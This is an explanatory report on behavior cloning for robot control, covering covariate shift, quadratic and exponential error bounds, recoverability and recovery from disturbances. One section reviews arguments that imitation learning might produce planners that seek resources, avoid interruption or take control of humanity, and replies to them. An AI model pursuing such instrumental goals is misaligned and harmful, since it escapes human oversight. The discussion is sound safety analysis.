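# Compounding errors in behavior cloning, and recovery from unfamiliar states as a test of goal-directedness

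## Behavior cloning and the question of what a cloned agent is doing

Behavior cloning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. A person performs the task many times by operating the machine, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's command at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a model, now usually a neural network, that predicts the command from the sensor readings. Once the predictions are good enough, they control the machine in place of the person's commands. Behavior cloning is a form of imitation learning, which builds controllers from examples of skilled behavior.

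*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, among the first successes of behavior cloning. Its network had an input layer of 30 by 32 units for the image, five hidden units, and an output layer that picked a driving command. Large-scale robot control today relies mainly on behavior cloning, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). Many of the newest systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

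People put a cup on a shelf because they want it there. A model that copies them well makes the same movements and looks just as purposeful, so its success does not show whether it is pursuing that result or only repeating movements that led to it before. An observer can learn more by watching what the model does after something goes wrong.

### The vocabulary, with a cup and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm beside a table has to place a cup on a shelf. The *state* is the full condition of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, including the joint angles, where the cup is, how much water is in it, and whether a box blocks the shelf. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives through its sensors. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) divides the observation into the robot's own configuration, including its gripper, and a description of the scene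 around it.

Copying can fail when the agent's observations leave out part of the state that the demonstrator is responding to. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who steers a robot around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when there is no obstacle.

An *action* is the command for one step. For the cup arm, an action is a target angle for each joint plus an instruction to the gripper. A separate low-level controller drives the motors until the joints reach their targets. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and keeps $s$ even for agents that receive only an observation.

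A *demonstration* is one recorded performance of the task, a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. Here the demonstrators are people who move the arm with a hand controller, which is called teleoperation. A *rollout* is the corresponding sequence when the policy is in control. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps in the task. If each recording lasts ten seconds and the arm accepts 50 commands a second, $T$ is 500.

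An *open-loop* controller takes one observation at the start and issues all its commands without taking another. A *closed-loop* controller takes a new observation before each command, so the effects of its earlier actions can change what it does next. Real machines often combine the two. In a stunt-flying model helicopter that Osa and colleagues describe, one part of the system fixed the flight path in advance and never revised it in the air, while another tracked the helicopter's motion and corrected the controls to keep it on that path.

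Cloned robots commonly mix open-loop and closed-loop control by using an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the robot executes the first part of a chunk, takes another observation, and generates a new chunk. Park and Levine call this "open-loop" control, although it is open-loop only within a chunk. If the cup arm executes 25 steps at a time, it acts for half a second without a new observation, and a bump at the start of that period doesn't affect its commands until the end.

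### What the training objective rewards

Suppose there are 100 recordings of the cup task. At 500 steps each, that makes 50,000 pairs of a state and an action. Behavior cloning treats them as questions with known answers and looks for the policy that answers best. In Santana's notation, lightly adapted, it seeks

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

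where $M$ is the number of pairs, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, $f(s_j,\theta)$ is the network's output for state $s_j$, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the output departs from the recorded action $a_j$. For joint angles and other continuous commands, a common loss is the squared distance $\lVert a_j - f(s_j,\theta) \rVert^2$. For a fixed menu of actions, the usual loss is $-\ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$, which is small when the policy gives the demonstrator's choice a high probability. Training nudges $\theta$ in whatever direction lowers the loss on a small random batch of pairs, then repeats this with other batches many times.

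Averaging can itself cause errors. If half of the demonstrators carried the cup to the left of a lamp and half to the right, minimizing the squared loss leads to a command between the two, which sends the cup into the lamp. This is one reason many recent systems learn a distribution over action sequences and sample from it. Diffusion and flow matching, which Park and Levine name as the most popular techniques, both work this way.

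The loss compares predicted commands with recorded ones, and no term measures whether the cup ended up on the shelf. The algorithm also shuffles the recorded pairs, so it makes no difference to the loss that step 212 followed step 211. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the point about outcomes. It assumes that every state has a cost, a measure of how badly things are going, and notes that the learner never observes this cost, only the recorded pairs.

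A policy can therefore score well for reasons that have little to do with the task. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver may attend to the timing of the light, to pedestrians, or to what they were already doing. But in the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so a network with access to the previous action can predict the next one almost perfectly from that alone, even on held-out recordings. On the road, if the network brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input, so it outputs "brake" again, and the car keeps braking long after a human driver would have moved on.

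### Covariate shift

The car has run into *covariate shift*, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Write $d_E$ for the distribution of states in the demonstrations and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that the policy reaches when it is in control. Covariate shift is the gap between $d_E$ and $d_\pi$. Training lowers the average loss over $d_E$, while the policy's success depends on what it does over $d_\pi$. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. The inputs change, and the right response to each input stays the same.)

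The problem does not matter in many uses of supervised learning. For example, a program that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one it sorts. But a controller's output affects its next input, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The action changes the world, which the policy then observes, and some policies also receive their own previous action directly, as the braking car did.

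The first small departure from the demonstrations can have many causes. The network may be too small to reproduce what the demonstrators did, or there may be too few recordings. Santana also lists sensor noise, delays between command and movement, physics that varies between runs, and the demonstrators' own overshoots and hesitations, which the network copies. Suppose the gripper ends up two centimeters to the left of any position in the recordings. It is then in an *off-distribution state*, one that the training data covers poorly or not at all. The network still outputs a command there, but its output in that state was never compared with a demonstrator's during training. If the command is poor, the next state may be even further from the training data, and the mistakes can add up over the remaining steps.

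Closed-loop control helps only to a limited extent here. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that feedback lets a robot respond to a deviation but does not ensure that the demonstrations cover its new situation. A robot arm can detect that it is two centimeters off and still have no demonstrations of how to correct the error. Procedures such as DAgger supply the missing data by asking an expert for the right action in the states that the learner actually reaches.

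A bump moves a cloned agent into an unfamiliar state at once, whereas drift from compounding errors does so gradually. Because the bump comes from outside the agent, an experimenter can choose when it happens and how large it is.

### Three things the bumped arm might do

Someone walks past and knocks the arm while it is carrying the cup.

In *trajectory replay*, the arm produces the demonstrated movements whether or not they still fit. If the knock sent the cup rolling across the table, the empty gripper still rises to the shelf, opens, and withdraws. If someone has moved the shelf aside, the gripper releases the cup where the shelf used to be. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define completion by physical effects, such as changes in objects and contact, so merely producing a plausible sequence of actions does not count. An open-loop controller can replay a trajectory,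 and so can a closed-loop policy if its output depends on the arm's own joint angles and hardly at all on the cup.

*Path return* means that the arm steers back to states seen in the demonstrations and continues from there. After a light knock, the gripper moves back into the corridor through which the demonstrators carried the cup and finishes the task. If the cup has dropped onto the spot where the demonstrations began, the arm may pick it up again, because a cup standing there is also a demonstrated state. Path return fails when there is no way back, for instance when a box blocks the corridor.

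An *outcome-seeking* arm takes whatever actions get the cup onto the shelf, including ones nobody demonstrated. If a box is in the corridor, the arm reaches around the far side of it. If the cup is lying on its side, the arm lifts it by the rim, although everyone in the recordings used the handle.

An observer cannot tell these three rules apart on an undisturbed run. They can all give the same command in every recorded state, so they can all have the same loss, and counting successful placements under ordinary conditions will not distinguish them. They differ only in states that the training objective does not cover. What the arm does in those states depends on how the network generalizes, which depends on its architecture, its inputs and the variety of the recordings.

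A robot arm may recover from a push because of its low-level motor controller rather than anything its policy learned. If the actions are target joint angles, as assumed above, an arm knocked sideways will spring back to its path even when the policy only replays a recorded sequence of actions, because the motors keep pulling toward the next target. If the actions are instead small movements relative to the arm's current position, as in the simulated robots that Park and Levine use, the same replay leaves the arm off its path and carries the cup past the shelf.

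Recordings of human demonstrators also include recoveries, because people fumble and then correct themselves. Park and Levine wrote programs to imitate human demonstrators, and had them make occasional mistakes and recover from them. A policy trained on such data may regrasp a dropped cup because the data contains many examples of regrasping. In that case the policy is reproducing the examples, however competent it looks, and calling it outcome-seeking requires some reason to think that the recovery goes beyond them.

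The labels describe behavior in a given situation, so one arm may get different labels in different situations, such as path return after a nudge and replay once the cup is out of view. By contrast, Osa and colleagues make a more familiar distinction between training methods that replicate behavior directly (behavior cloning) and those that infer the demonstrator's hidden objective (inverse reinforcement learning). Whether behavior cloning can still produce a policy that behaves as if it had that objective is a separate and harder question.

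### Why the difference matters

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume agents that pursue an outcome across a wide range of situations. According to these arguments, such an agent would tend to seek more resources and fewer interruptions as *instrumental goals*, meaning goals that serve some other end, because both help with almost any outcome. A system that only replays movements doesn't raise this concern, though it may still cause damage. This is why it matters whether imitation produces agents that pursue outcomes.

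David Krueger (2019), in the forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitation learning might produce an AI that plans. A flexible model with a preference for simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process that generates those decisions, which involves planning. Because the approximation will not be exact, the AI could plan with the wrong aims, and it would then probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous. In his example, a person plans over a limited period or for limited stakes, and the model infers the same kind of planning without the limits. The argument applies to imitating anything that plans far ahead, not only humans. In the discussion under the post, Krueger traced the argument to an intuition that a preference for simple models favors something like a planner over something like a lookup table.

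Krueger listed objections to his own argument. The human may be acting on information that the model lacks, so the model's solution may look quite different. Small errors of imitation may be harmless, and designers could restrict the model to forms that cannot plan. He said he was significantly uncertain about how much the issue matters.

The most direct reply comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. They argue that anyone who concludes otherwise must carefully defend every step of their reasoning.

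Cohen and Hutter then restate Krueger's argument that doing something optimally is often a simpler concept than doing it as a human would, so a learner trained to imitate humans will come to optimize instead. They reply that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones would be oddly cumbersome. They also say the argument fails to distinguish between ordinary careful human effort, which the data contains, and taking over the world to guarantee the result, which the data doesn't contain and which is easy to tell apart from ordinary effort. Answering a related argument, they add that a model may need to compute a plan to predict a person who plans, but that this doesn't imply the model will carry out the plan.

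The reply is strong when the recordings distinguish a human from a relentless optimizer, but weaker when they don't. Krueger's example seems to be such a case, since planners with and without limits can act identically over a long run of ordinary decisions. Cohen and Hutter would answer that the rest of the data still favors the human-like model. That answer depends on the policy imitating well in situations unlike the recorded ones, where cloned policies are least dependable, though a policy that fails there may just be clumsy rather than a relentless optimizer.

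Cohen and Hutter's account allows an imitator to have ordinary aims; a faithful copy of a person would fetch the cup if it rolled away. So an arm that retrieves the cup by a route nobody demonstrated is compatible with both sides' accounts. It would count against a third view, that cloning produces only replay.

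## How a cloned policy's mistakes add up over a long task

An arm that issues one wrong command in a thousand sounds reliable. How reliable it is depends on what follows the wrong command, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

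$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The policy $\pi$ is the clone, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator, usually called the expert in this theory. Every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is a policy's expected total cost over the $T$ steps of the task. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from $d_E$, the distribution of states in the demonstrations. Training reduces this rate. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further effect, the clone's expected total cost would exceed the expert's by $T\varepsilon$, but the bound allows an excess of $T^2\varepsilon$.

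To see why, suppose that both policies are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in a given state, and that they start in the same state and meet the same chance events. While the clone keeps choosing the expert's actions, it passes through exactly the states the expert would. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the clone's error rate in the states the expert visits at step $t$. The probability that the clone's first mistake comes at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that mistake the clone may be anywhere. At worst it pays a cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end, while the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake can come gives

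$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$, so the $\varepsilon_t$ sum to $T\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong as a result.

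If the clone is equally likely to err at every step, the middle sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. The clone reaches the full bound only if its mistakes come early. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the clone's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$. This is the cost when the clone errs only in its first action and never recovers. Because all its errors fall on one of the $T$ steps, a clone with an average error rate of $\varepsilon$ can get that action wrong with probability $\varepsilon T$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, one run in ten starts wrongly and costs 100, so the average extra cost is about 10.

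Kääriäinen had already found quadratic growth in 2006, in a setting with no robot at all. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs at rate $\varepsilon$, but in use it receives its own previous output. According to a footnote by Ross and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ items can then reach

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

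A sequence of zeros and ones in which every item repeats the one before gives exactly this number. Suppose the program copies its input, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it writes the other digit. After one slip it goes on copying the wrong digit until another slip happens to put it right, so item $t$ is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. That has probability $\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)/2$, and summing over $t$ yields the formula. For an error rate of 0.001 the figures are:

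| Length of sequence, $T$ | Mistakes if errors did not compound, $T\varepsilon$ | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 items to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of mistakes by 60. Growth slows after that because the program's error rate levels off at one half. Nearly all of the wrong digits are copied from an earlier wrong digit, so the output is wrong even though the program is doing what it learned to do.

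### Recoverability

The proof assumes the worst about everything after a mistake. Often the worst doesn't happen. A person who takes over an arm that has strayed two centimeters loses a moment and then finishes the job. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number $u$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert act for the remaining steps. Then $u$ is a number such that

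$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi_E(s)) \le u$$

for every action and every state the clone can reach. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the same quantity through lost reward instead of added cost and write it as $\mu$. This report's word for it is *recoverability*, and a small $u$ means that a task is highly recoverable.

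If the expert needs 20 extra steps to recover from a slip, $u$ is about 20 however long the task is. If the cup is made of glass and one wrong command drops it, $u$ can be as large as $T$. $u$ depends on the expert as well as the task. In Kääriäinen's sequence, an expert who knows the correct digits corrects a slip at the next item, so $u$ is 1, but an expert who only copies the previous digit would carry the slip to the end.

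With this number, Ross and colleagues prove a second bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

If the expert takes over from the clone after 41 steps instead of 40, the clone chooses one more action. That action worsens the result by at most $u$, and has no effect if the expert would have chosen the same one. It takes $T$ such changes to go from a run that the expert controls throughout to one that the clone controls throughout, and together they worsen the result by at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$.

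Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the clone's error rate over $d_\pi$, the states that the clone itself reaches. Behavior cloning controls only $\varepsilon$, the error rate over the expert's states, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ can be very different. Suppose a step costs 1 if the clone disagrees with the expert and 0 if it agrees. Then $u$ is at most 1, because once the expert takes over, it never disagrees with itself, and no task could be more recoverable. Yet a clone that errs in its first action and lands in a state outside the demonstrations may disagree at every step from then on, in which case its expected cost is again $T^2\varepsilon$. The expert could have recovered at once, but the demonstrations don't show the clone how. DAgger's guarantee depends on reducing $\varepsilon_\pi$ itself.

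A failed disturbance test is therefore informative about the clone only if the expert would have recovered from the same disturbance. If a knock shatters the cup, for example, no policy could finish the task.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

The quadratic bound motivated methods that can query an expert during training. Foster and colleagues asked how much of the quadratic growth remains when the analysis counts demonstrations instead of assuming a fixed error rate. Their main result holds under three conditions. Training uses the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. The policy has the same parameters at every step, as a single network does. The policy class, the set of all policies the network can represent, contains the expert.

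The older argument gives a loose bound partly because of how it adds up mistakes. In the cup task with $T = 500$, suppose the clone disagrees with the expert somewhere in 2% of the demonstrations. At most 2% of its own runs then leave the expert's path, and each has a cost of at most 500, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If the clone disagrees just once in each of those demonstrations, its error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, is 0.00004, and $T^2\varepsilon$ is also 10. But if it disagrees at every step of those same demonstrations, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 5,000, ten times the highest possible cost of a run. The useful quantity is the probability of leaving the expert's path at all, which the error rate per step can badly misrepresent.

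The logarithmic loss controls that quantity directly. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities over the steps of one demonstration gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the probability of the whole sequence of actions. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as finding the policy under which the complete recordings are most likely, a standard problem with known guarantees. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the result for $n$ demonstrations and a class $\Pi$ of finitely many policies:

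$$D_H^2(\text{clone's runs}, \text{expert's runs}) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Similar bounds hold for infinite classes such as neural networks, with a measure of the class's complexity in place of $\ln|\Pi|$. The horizon does not appear on the right-hand side.

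If the expert is deterministic, the clone's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most $R$ times the square of this distance, where $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound on the shortfall is proportional to $T\ln|\Pi|/n$. This is linear in the horizon, whereas the older analysis gave $T^2\ln|\Pi|/n$. If the only reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf at the end, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

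Sharing parameters across steps keeps $\ln|\Pi|$ from growing with the length of the task. With a separate network for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ is $T$ times larger, so the factor of $T$ returns. The loss also matters. Rohatgi and colleagues credit the 2024 analysis with showing that the logarithmic loss has better horizon dependence than the squared loss or a plain count of disagreements, even when the policy class contains the expert.

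Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on two tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body walks using continuous actions, while the Atari game BeamRider has a fixed set of actions. They varied the horizon and the number of demonstrations, and the clone's shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon in either task. The Walker2d result is more surprising, because *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

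The guarantee is weaker for stochastic experts, whose actions are partly random. The shortfall is bounded by $R$ times the distance itself, which shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If reward accrues at every step, keeping the total shortfall constant can require a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that replaces $R$, in the slowly shrinking term, with a measure of how much the expert's random choices change future reward. Passing a lamp on the left or right at random adds nothing to this measure if both sides work equally well, but random choices that sometimes spill the water increase it.

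The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the policy class, letting the learner query the expert during training cannot improve on log-loss cloning, even in easy environments. This is a strong result for cloning, but it covers only undisturbed runs. If someone knocks the arm into a state the expert never visits, the guarantee no longer applies. A clone that meets the guarantee's conditions does well because it seldom leaves the expert's path, so it can finish a very long task without ever having to recover. A long successful run is therefore poor evidence that the clone could steer back, and weaker evidence that it seeks the outcome.

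### Why some benchmarks never show the problem

Spencer and colleagues had reached a compatible view in 2021 by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. They assumed unlimited demonstrations, setting aside the question of how many a learner needs. They use the example of a drone learning to fly through a forest.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy. With enough recordings, the clone's error rate goes to zero, so no errors remain to compound. They recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a broad enough policy class.

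In the *hard* regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, so some error is unavoidable, and the clone reaches states that the expert never visits. The demonstrations do not show how to return from those states, so in the worst case the total error inevitably grows on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ unless the learner can consult the expert again.

Between these lies what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The class still does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state that the clone reaches at least occasionally. Formally, no state is more than $C$ times as likely under the clone as under the expert. The extra cost of plain behavior cloning is then at most

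$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

For $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 2$ and $C = 5$, the bound is 1, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound alone. ALICE, a proposed family of algorithms, removes the factor $C$ under various assumptions. ALICE uses a simulator to find which states the clone reaches and adjusts the training loss accordingly, without new input from the expert.

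Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks common in imitation-learning research all fell into the easy regime. Plain behavior cloning solved them well when the policy class was unrestricted, so researchers who compared methods on them could not have observed the compounding that others reported from self-driving cars. The same caution applies to Walker2d and BeamRider. The experts there were neural networks, which another network can represent closely, so the flat curves confirm the theory where its conditions hold. We can infer little from them about cloning a human demonstrator who sees things that the robot's cameras do not.

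The regimes also affect what a recovery means. In the Goldilocks regime, the recordings include the expert's actions in the states the clone has to return from, so a clone that returns may just be reproducing those actions. In the hard regime, no recording covers such states. A clone that returns from one has gone beyond the demonstrated corrections, although a lucky generalization or a springy motor controller could produce the same movement. In the easy regime, the clone's match with the expert covers only states the expert visits, and an experimenter can always push the clone into others.

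The car that keeps braking after a yellow light belongs to the last two regimes. Other researchers had attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes a symptom of the expert's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that every relevant variable in those experiments was observable, so cloning would learn the right rule given unlimited and varied data. In their view, the failures come from limited data or a limited policy class, together with the clustering of errors. The braking network makes its few errors when the driver changes action, so its error rate stays low while each error does about as much harm as it could.

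### When no available policy matches the expert

A behavior cloning problem is *misspecified* when the policy class does not contain the expert. This happens easily, for example when the demonstrator acts on something that happened ten seconds ago but the policy sees only the current frame, or when a small network has to imitate a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, including for language models, since learning to predict the next word of a text is a special case of behavior cloning.

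The log-loss guarantee breaks down when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. Suppose the best policy in the class produces runs at a squared Hellinger distance of $\eta$ from the expert's. Over a task of $T$ steps, the policy that minimizes the log loss can end up at a squared distance of order $T\eta$, up to the maximum possible, even with unlimited demonstrations. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, $T\eta$ is 0.5, so training can settle on a poor policy even though a nearly perfect one is available.

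A policy with a lower error rate per step can still make mistakes in more runs. In a made-up example based on the cup task, policy A copies the expert perfectly in all but one run in a thousand, and in that run it is wrong at every step. Policy B has a 0.05% chance of a wrong action at each step. B's average error rate per step is half of A's, but over 500 steps about 22% of B's runs contain a mistake, compared with 0.1% of A's. Any training loss that adds up separate scores for each step can therefore rank B above A. If the policy class included the expert, the expert would beat both policies given enough data, and the problem would not arise.

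Foster and colleagues had found a partial exception. Log-loss training avoids the extra factor of $T$ if some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence, measured between their distributions of whole runs. This is a stricter measure than Hellinger distance and can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. The 2025 analysis also shows that the factor is never much worse than $T$, apart from a term for the allowed probability of failure, provided that no policy in the class makes any of the expert's actions vastly less likely than the expert does.

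Changing the single-step loss does not avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method built from single-step losses does worse than the best available policy on some task, by a factor that grows in proportion to $T$. This includes some methods that consult the expert during training. The researchers acknowledge that the mismatch between expert and policy class in their construction is exponentially small, $2^{-T}$, so the error is negligible even after multiplying by $T$. The theorem limits what anyone can prove about such losses in general, but does not predict that a particular robot will fail.

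They also show that the demonstrations contain the information needed to avoid this growth in error. A method called the $\rho$-estimator compares policies by the probabilities they give to whole recordings, and limits how much any single recording can count. It comes within a constant factor of the best policy in the class, whatever the horizon, without interacting with the expert or the environment. But it is impractical because it has to search over pairs of policies and handle products of $T$ ratios. They prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to matching it for one simple family of models.

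Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones do the most harm. This is compatible with the $\rho$-estimator result, though it appears to contradict it, because the two measure success differently. The $\rho$-estimator's guarantee compares the clone with the policy whose runs most resemble the expert's. If every policy in the class soon departs from the expert's path on a long task, even the closest one resembles the expert badly, and the guarantee is empty. Some of those policies may still get the cup to the shelf while others drop it, and recordings of an expert who makes none of their mistakes cannot always show which policies will succeed.

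Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the example of an expert who can walk a tightrope and a learner who cannot. Training the learner only in the states along the rope helps little. They prove that it helps to also train in the states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach, even if the expert never goes there. A policy trained this way may take a route that nobody demonstrated, because it cannot follow the demonstrated one.

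## Drift in physical control and the use of action chunks

The quadratic bound counts a step as a mistake whenever the clone's action differs from the expert's. This works for discrete choices, such as "brake" or "accelerate". But when the command is a number, such as a joint angle, a network almost never matches the expert exactly, so nearly every step counts as a mistake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. For a robot arm, the size of each error matters, and so does whether the arm's dynamics make it grow or shrink.

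A one-line system is enough to see the danger. Let $x(t)$ be the gripper's sideways offset from its intended path, in millimeters, and let $u(t)$ be the correction that the policy commands:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t)$$

With no correction, the offset $x$ grows by 10% a step. The expert commands $u = -0.6x$, which halves the offset at every step, since $1.1 - 0.6 = 0.5$. The expert keeps the offset so small that the recordings contain little evidence of how strong the correction is. If every recording starts within 0.01 mm of the path, the largest command in the data is 0.006 mm. In every recorded state, the command of a clone that uses $u = -0.05x$ differs from the expert's by at most 0.0055 mm, which is smaller than the positioning error of most robot arms.

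But the clone multiplies the offset by 1.05 at every step. After a 1 mm knock, the expert would bring the offset below 0.001 mm in ten steps, while the clone would increase it to about 130 mm in 100 steps. Even without a knock, an ordinary starting offset of 0.01 mm grows to 173 mm in 200 steps. A clone that had learned $u = -0.15x$ would shrink the offset by 5% a step, yet its training loss would be only slightly lower.

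No single command here is a large error, and the task is highly recoverable. An expert who took over at 130 mm would bring the offset below 1 mm in eight steps.

### Exponential error in systems that settle by themselves

The system above is unstable, meaning that the offset grows if nobody acts. Cloning might seem safe when the physics is more forgiving, as it is for an arm whose motors keep pulling it toward a target. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that it can still go wrong, even under a very strong form of stability. Take two copies of the same system, start them in different states $x_1$ and $x_1'$, and give them different commands $u_k$ and $u_k'$. The system is stable in this sense if

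$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1} \rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert$$

for some constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$. Any difference between the copies, whether in where they start or in a command along the way, fades by a constant factor per step.

A policy can destabilize a system that is stable on its own, because the policy's commands depend on the state. Suppose $x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)$, so that an offset fades without any command, and the expert commands $u = -0.4x$. A clone that has learned $u = +0.15x$ from nearly motionless recordings multiplies the offset by 1.05 at each step, as before. The clone's feedback causes this growth, so sending no command would have been safer.

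The theorem concerns "simple" policies, which are smooth functions of the current state, apart from any randomness that is the same in every state. It covers a family of control problems in which the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Some learning method can use $n$ demonstrations to reduce the error on the expert's states to about $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as a power of $n$. Yet for every method that returns a simple policy, the family contains a problem on which the clone's excess cost is at least proportional to $1.05^T \varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the policy may bend. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 39 billion over 500 steps, so in practice the excess cost reaches the ceiling. More demonstrations help very slowly, because the number needed to offset this factor grows exponentially with $T$.

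The result is about the policy and the data, so a better learning algorithm doesn't avoid it. It applies to plain cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without interaction with the environment, and offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function. It is a worst-case result and does not imply that a typical robot drifts this way.

### Two systems that produce the same recordings

The proof constructs two systems that yield identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With its free parameter set to 0.4, they are:

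$$\text{System A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

A prime marks the value at the next step, and the policy chooses both $u$ and $v$. Without control input, both systems settle to zero. In system A, $x$ would grow by 40% a step on its own, but its coupling to $y$ pulls it back.

In the demonstrations, $x$ starts at zero. In both systems the expert commands $u = -0.6y$ to cancel the influence of $y$, so $x$ stays at zero while $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings from A and B are therefore the same, and a clone trained on them has to copy $u = -0.6y$. In system A, this command removes the coupling that kept $x$ from growing.

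The clone also needs a response to a nonzero $x$, which it has never seen. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so its response there is about $u = ax$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies the offset by $1.4 + a$ in system A and by $-0.9 + a$ in system B. A settles only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and B only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes the offset grow by 15% a step in both systems. The experts use $a = -1.4$ in A and $a = +0.9$ in B, but the recordings don't show which expert the learner is copying.

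$x$ becomes nonzero only after a small error. The full construction causes one by adding a region where the expert's command is a curved function that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. A learner that knew the physics could avoid the failure by considering only policies that stabilize the actual system. A policy that ignored the recordings and always commanded zero would also be stable in both systems, but it would imitate the expert badly wherever $y$ is not zero.

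### When the physics is unstable, and when the data are spread out

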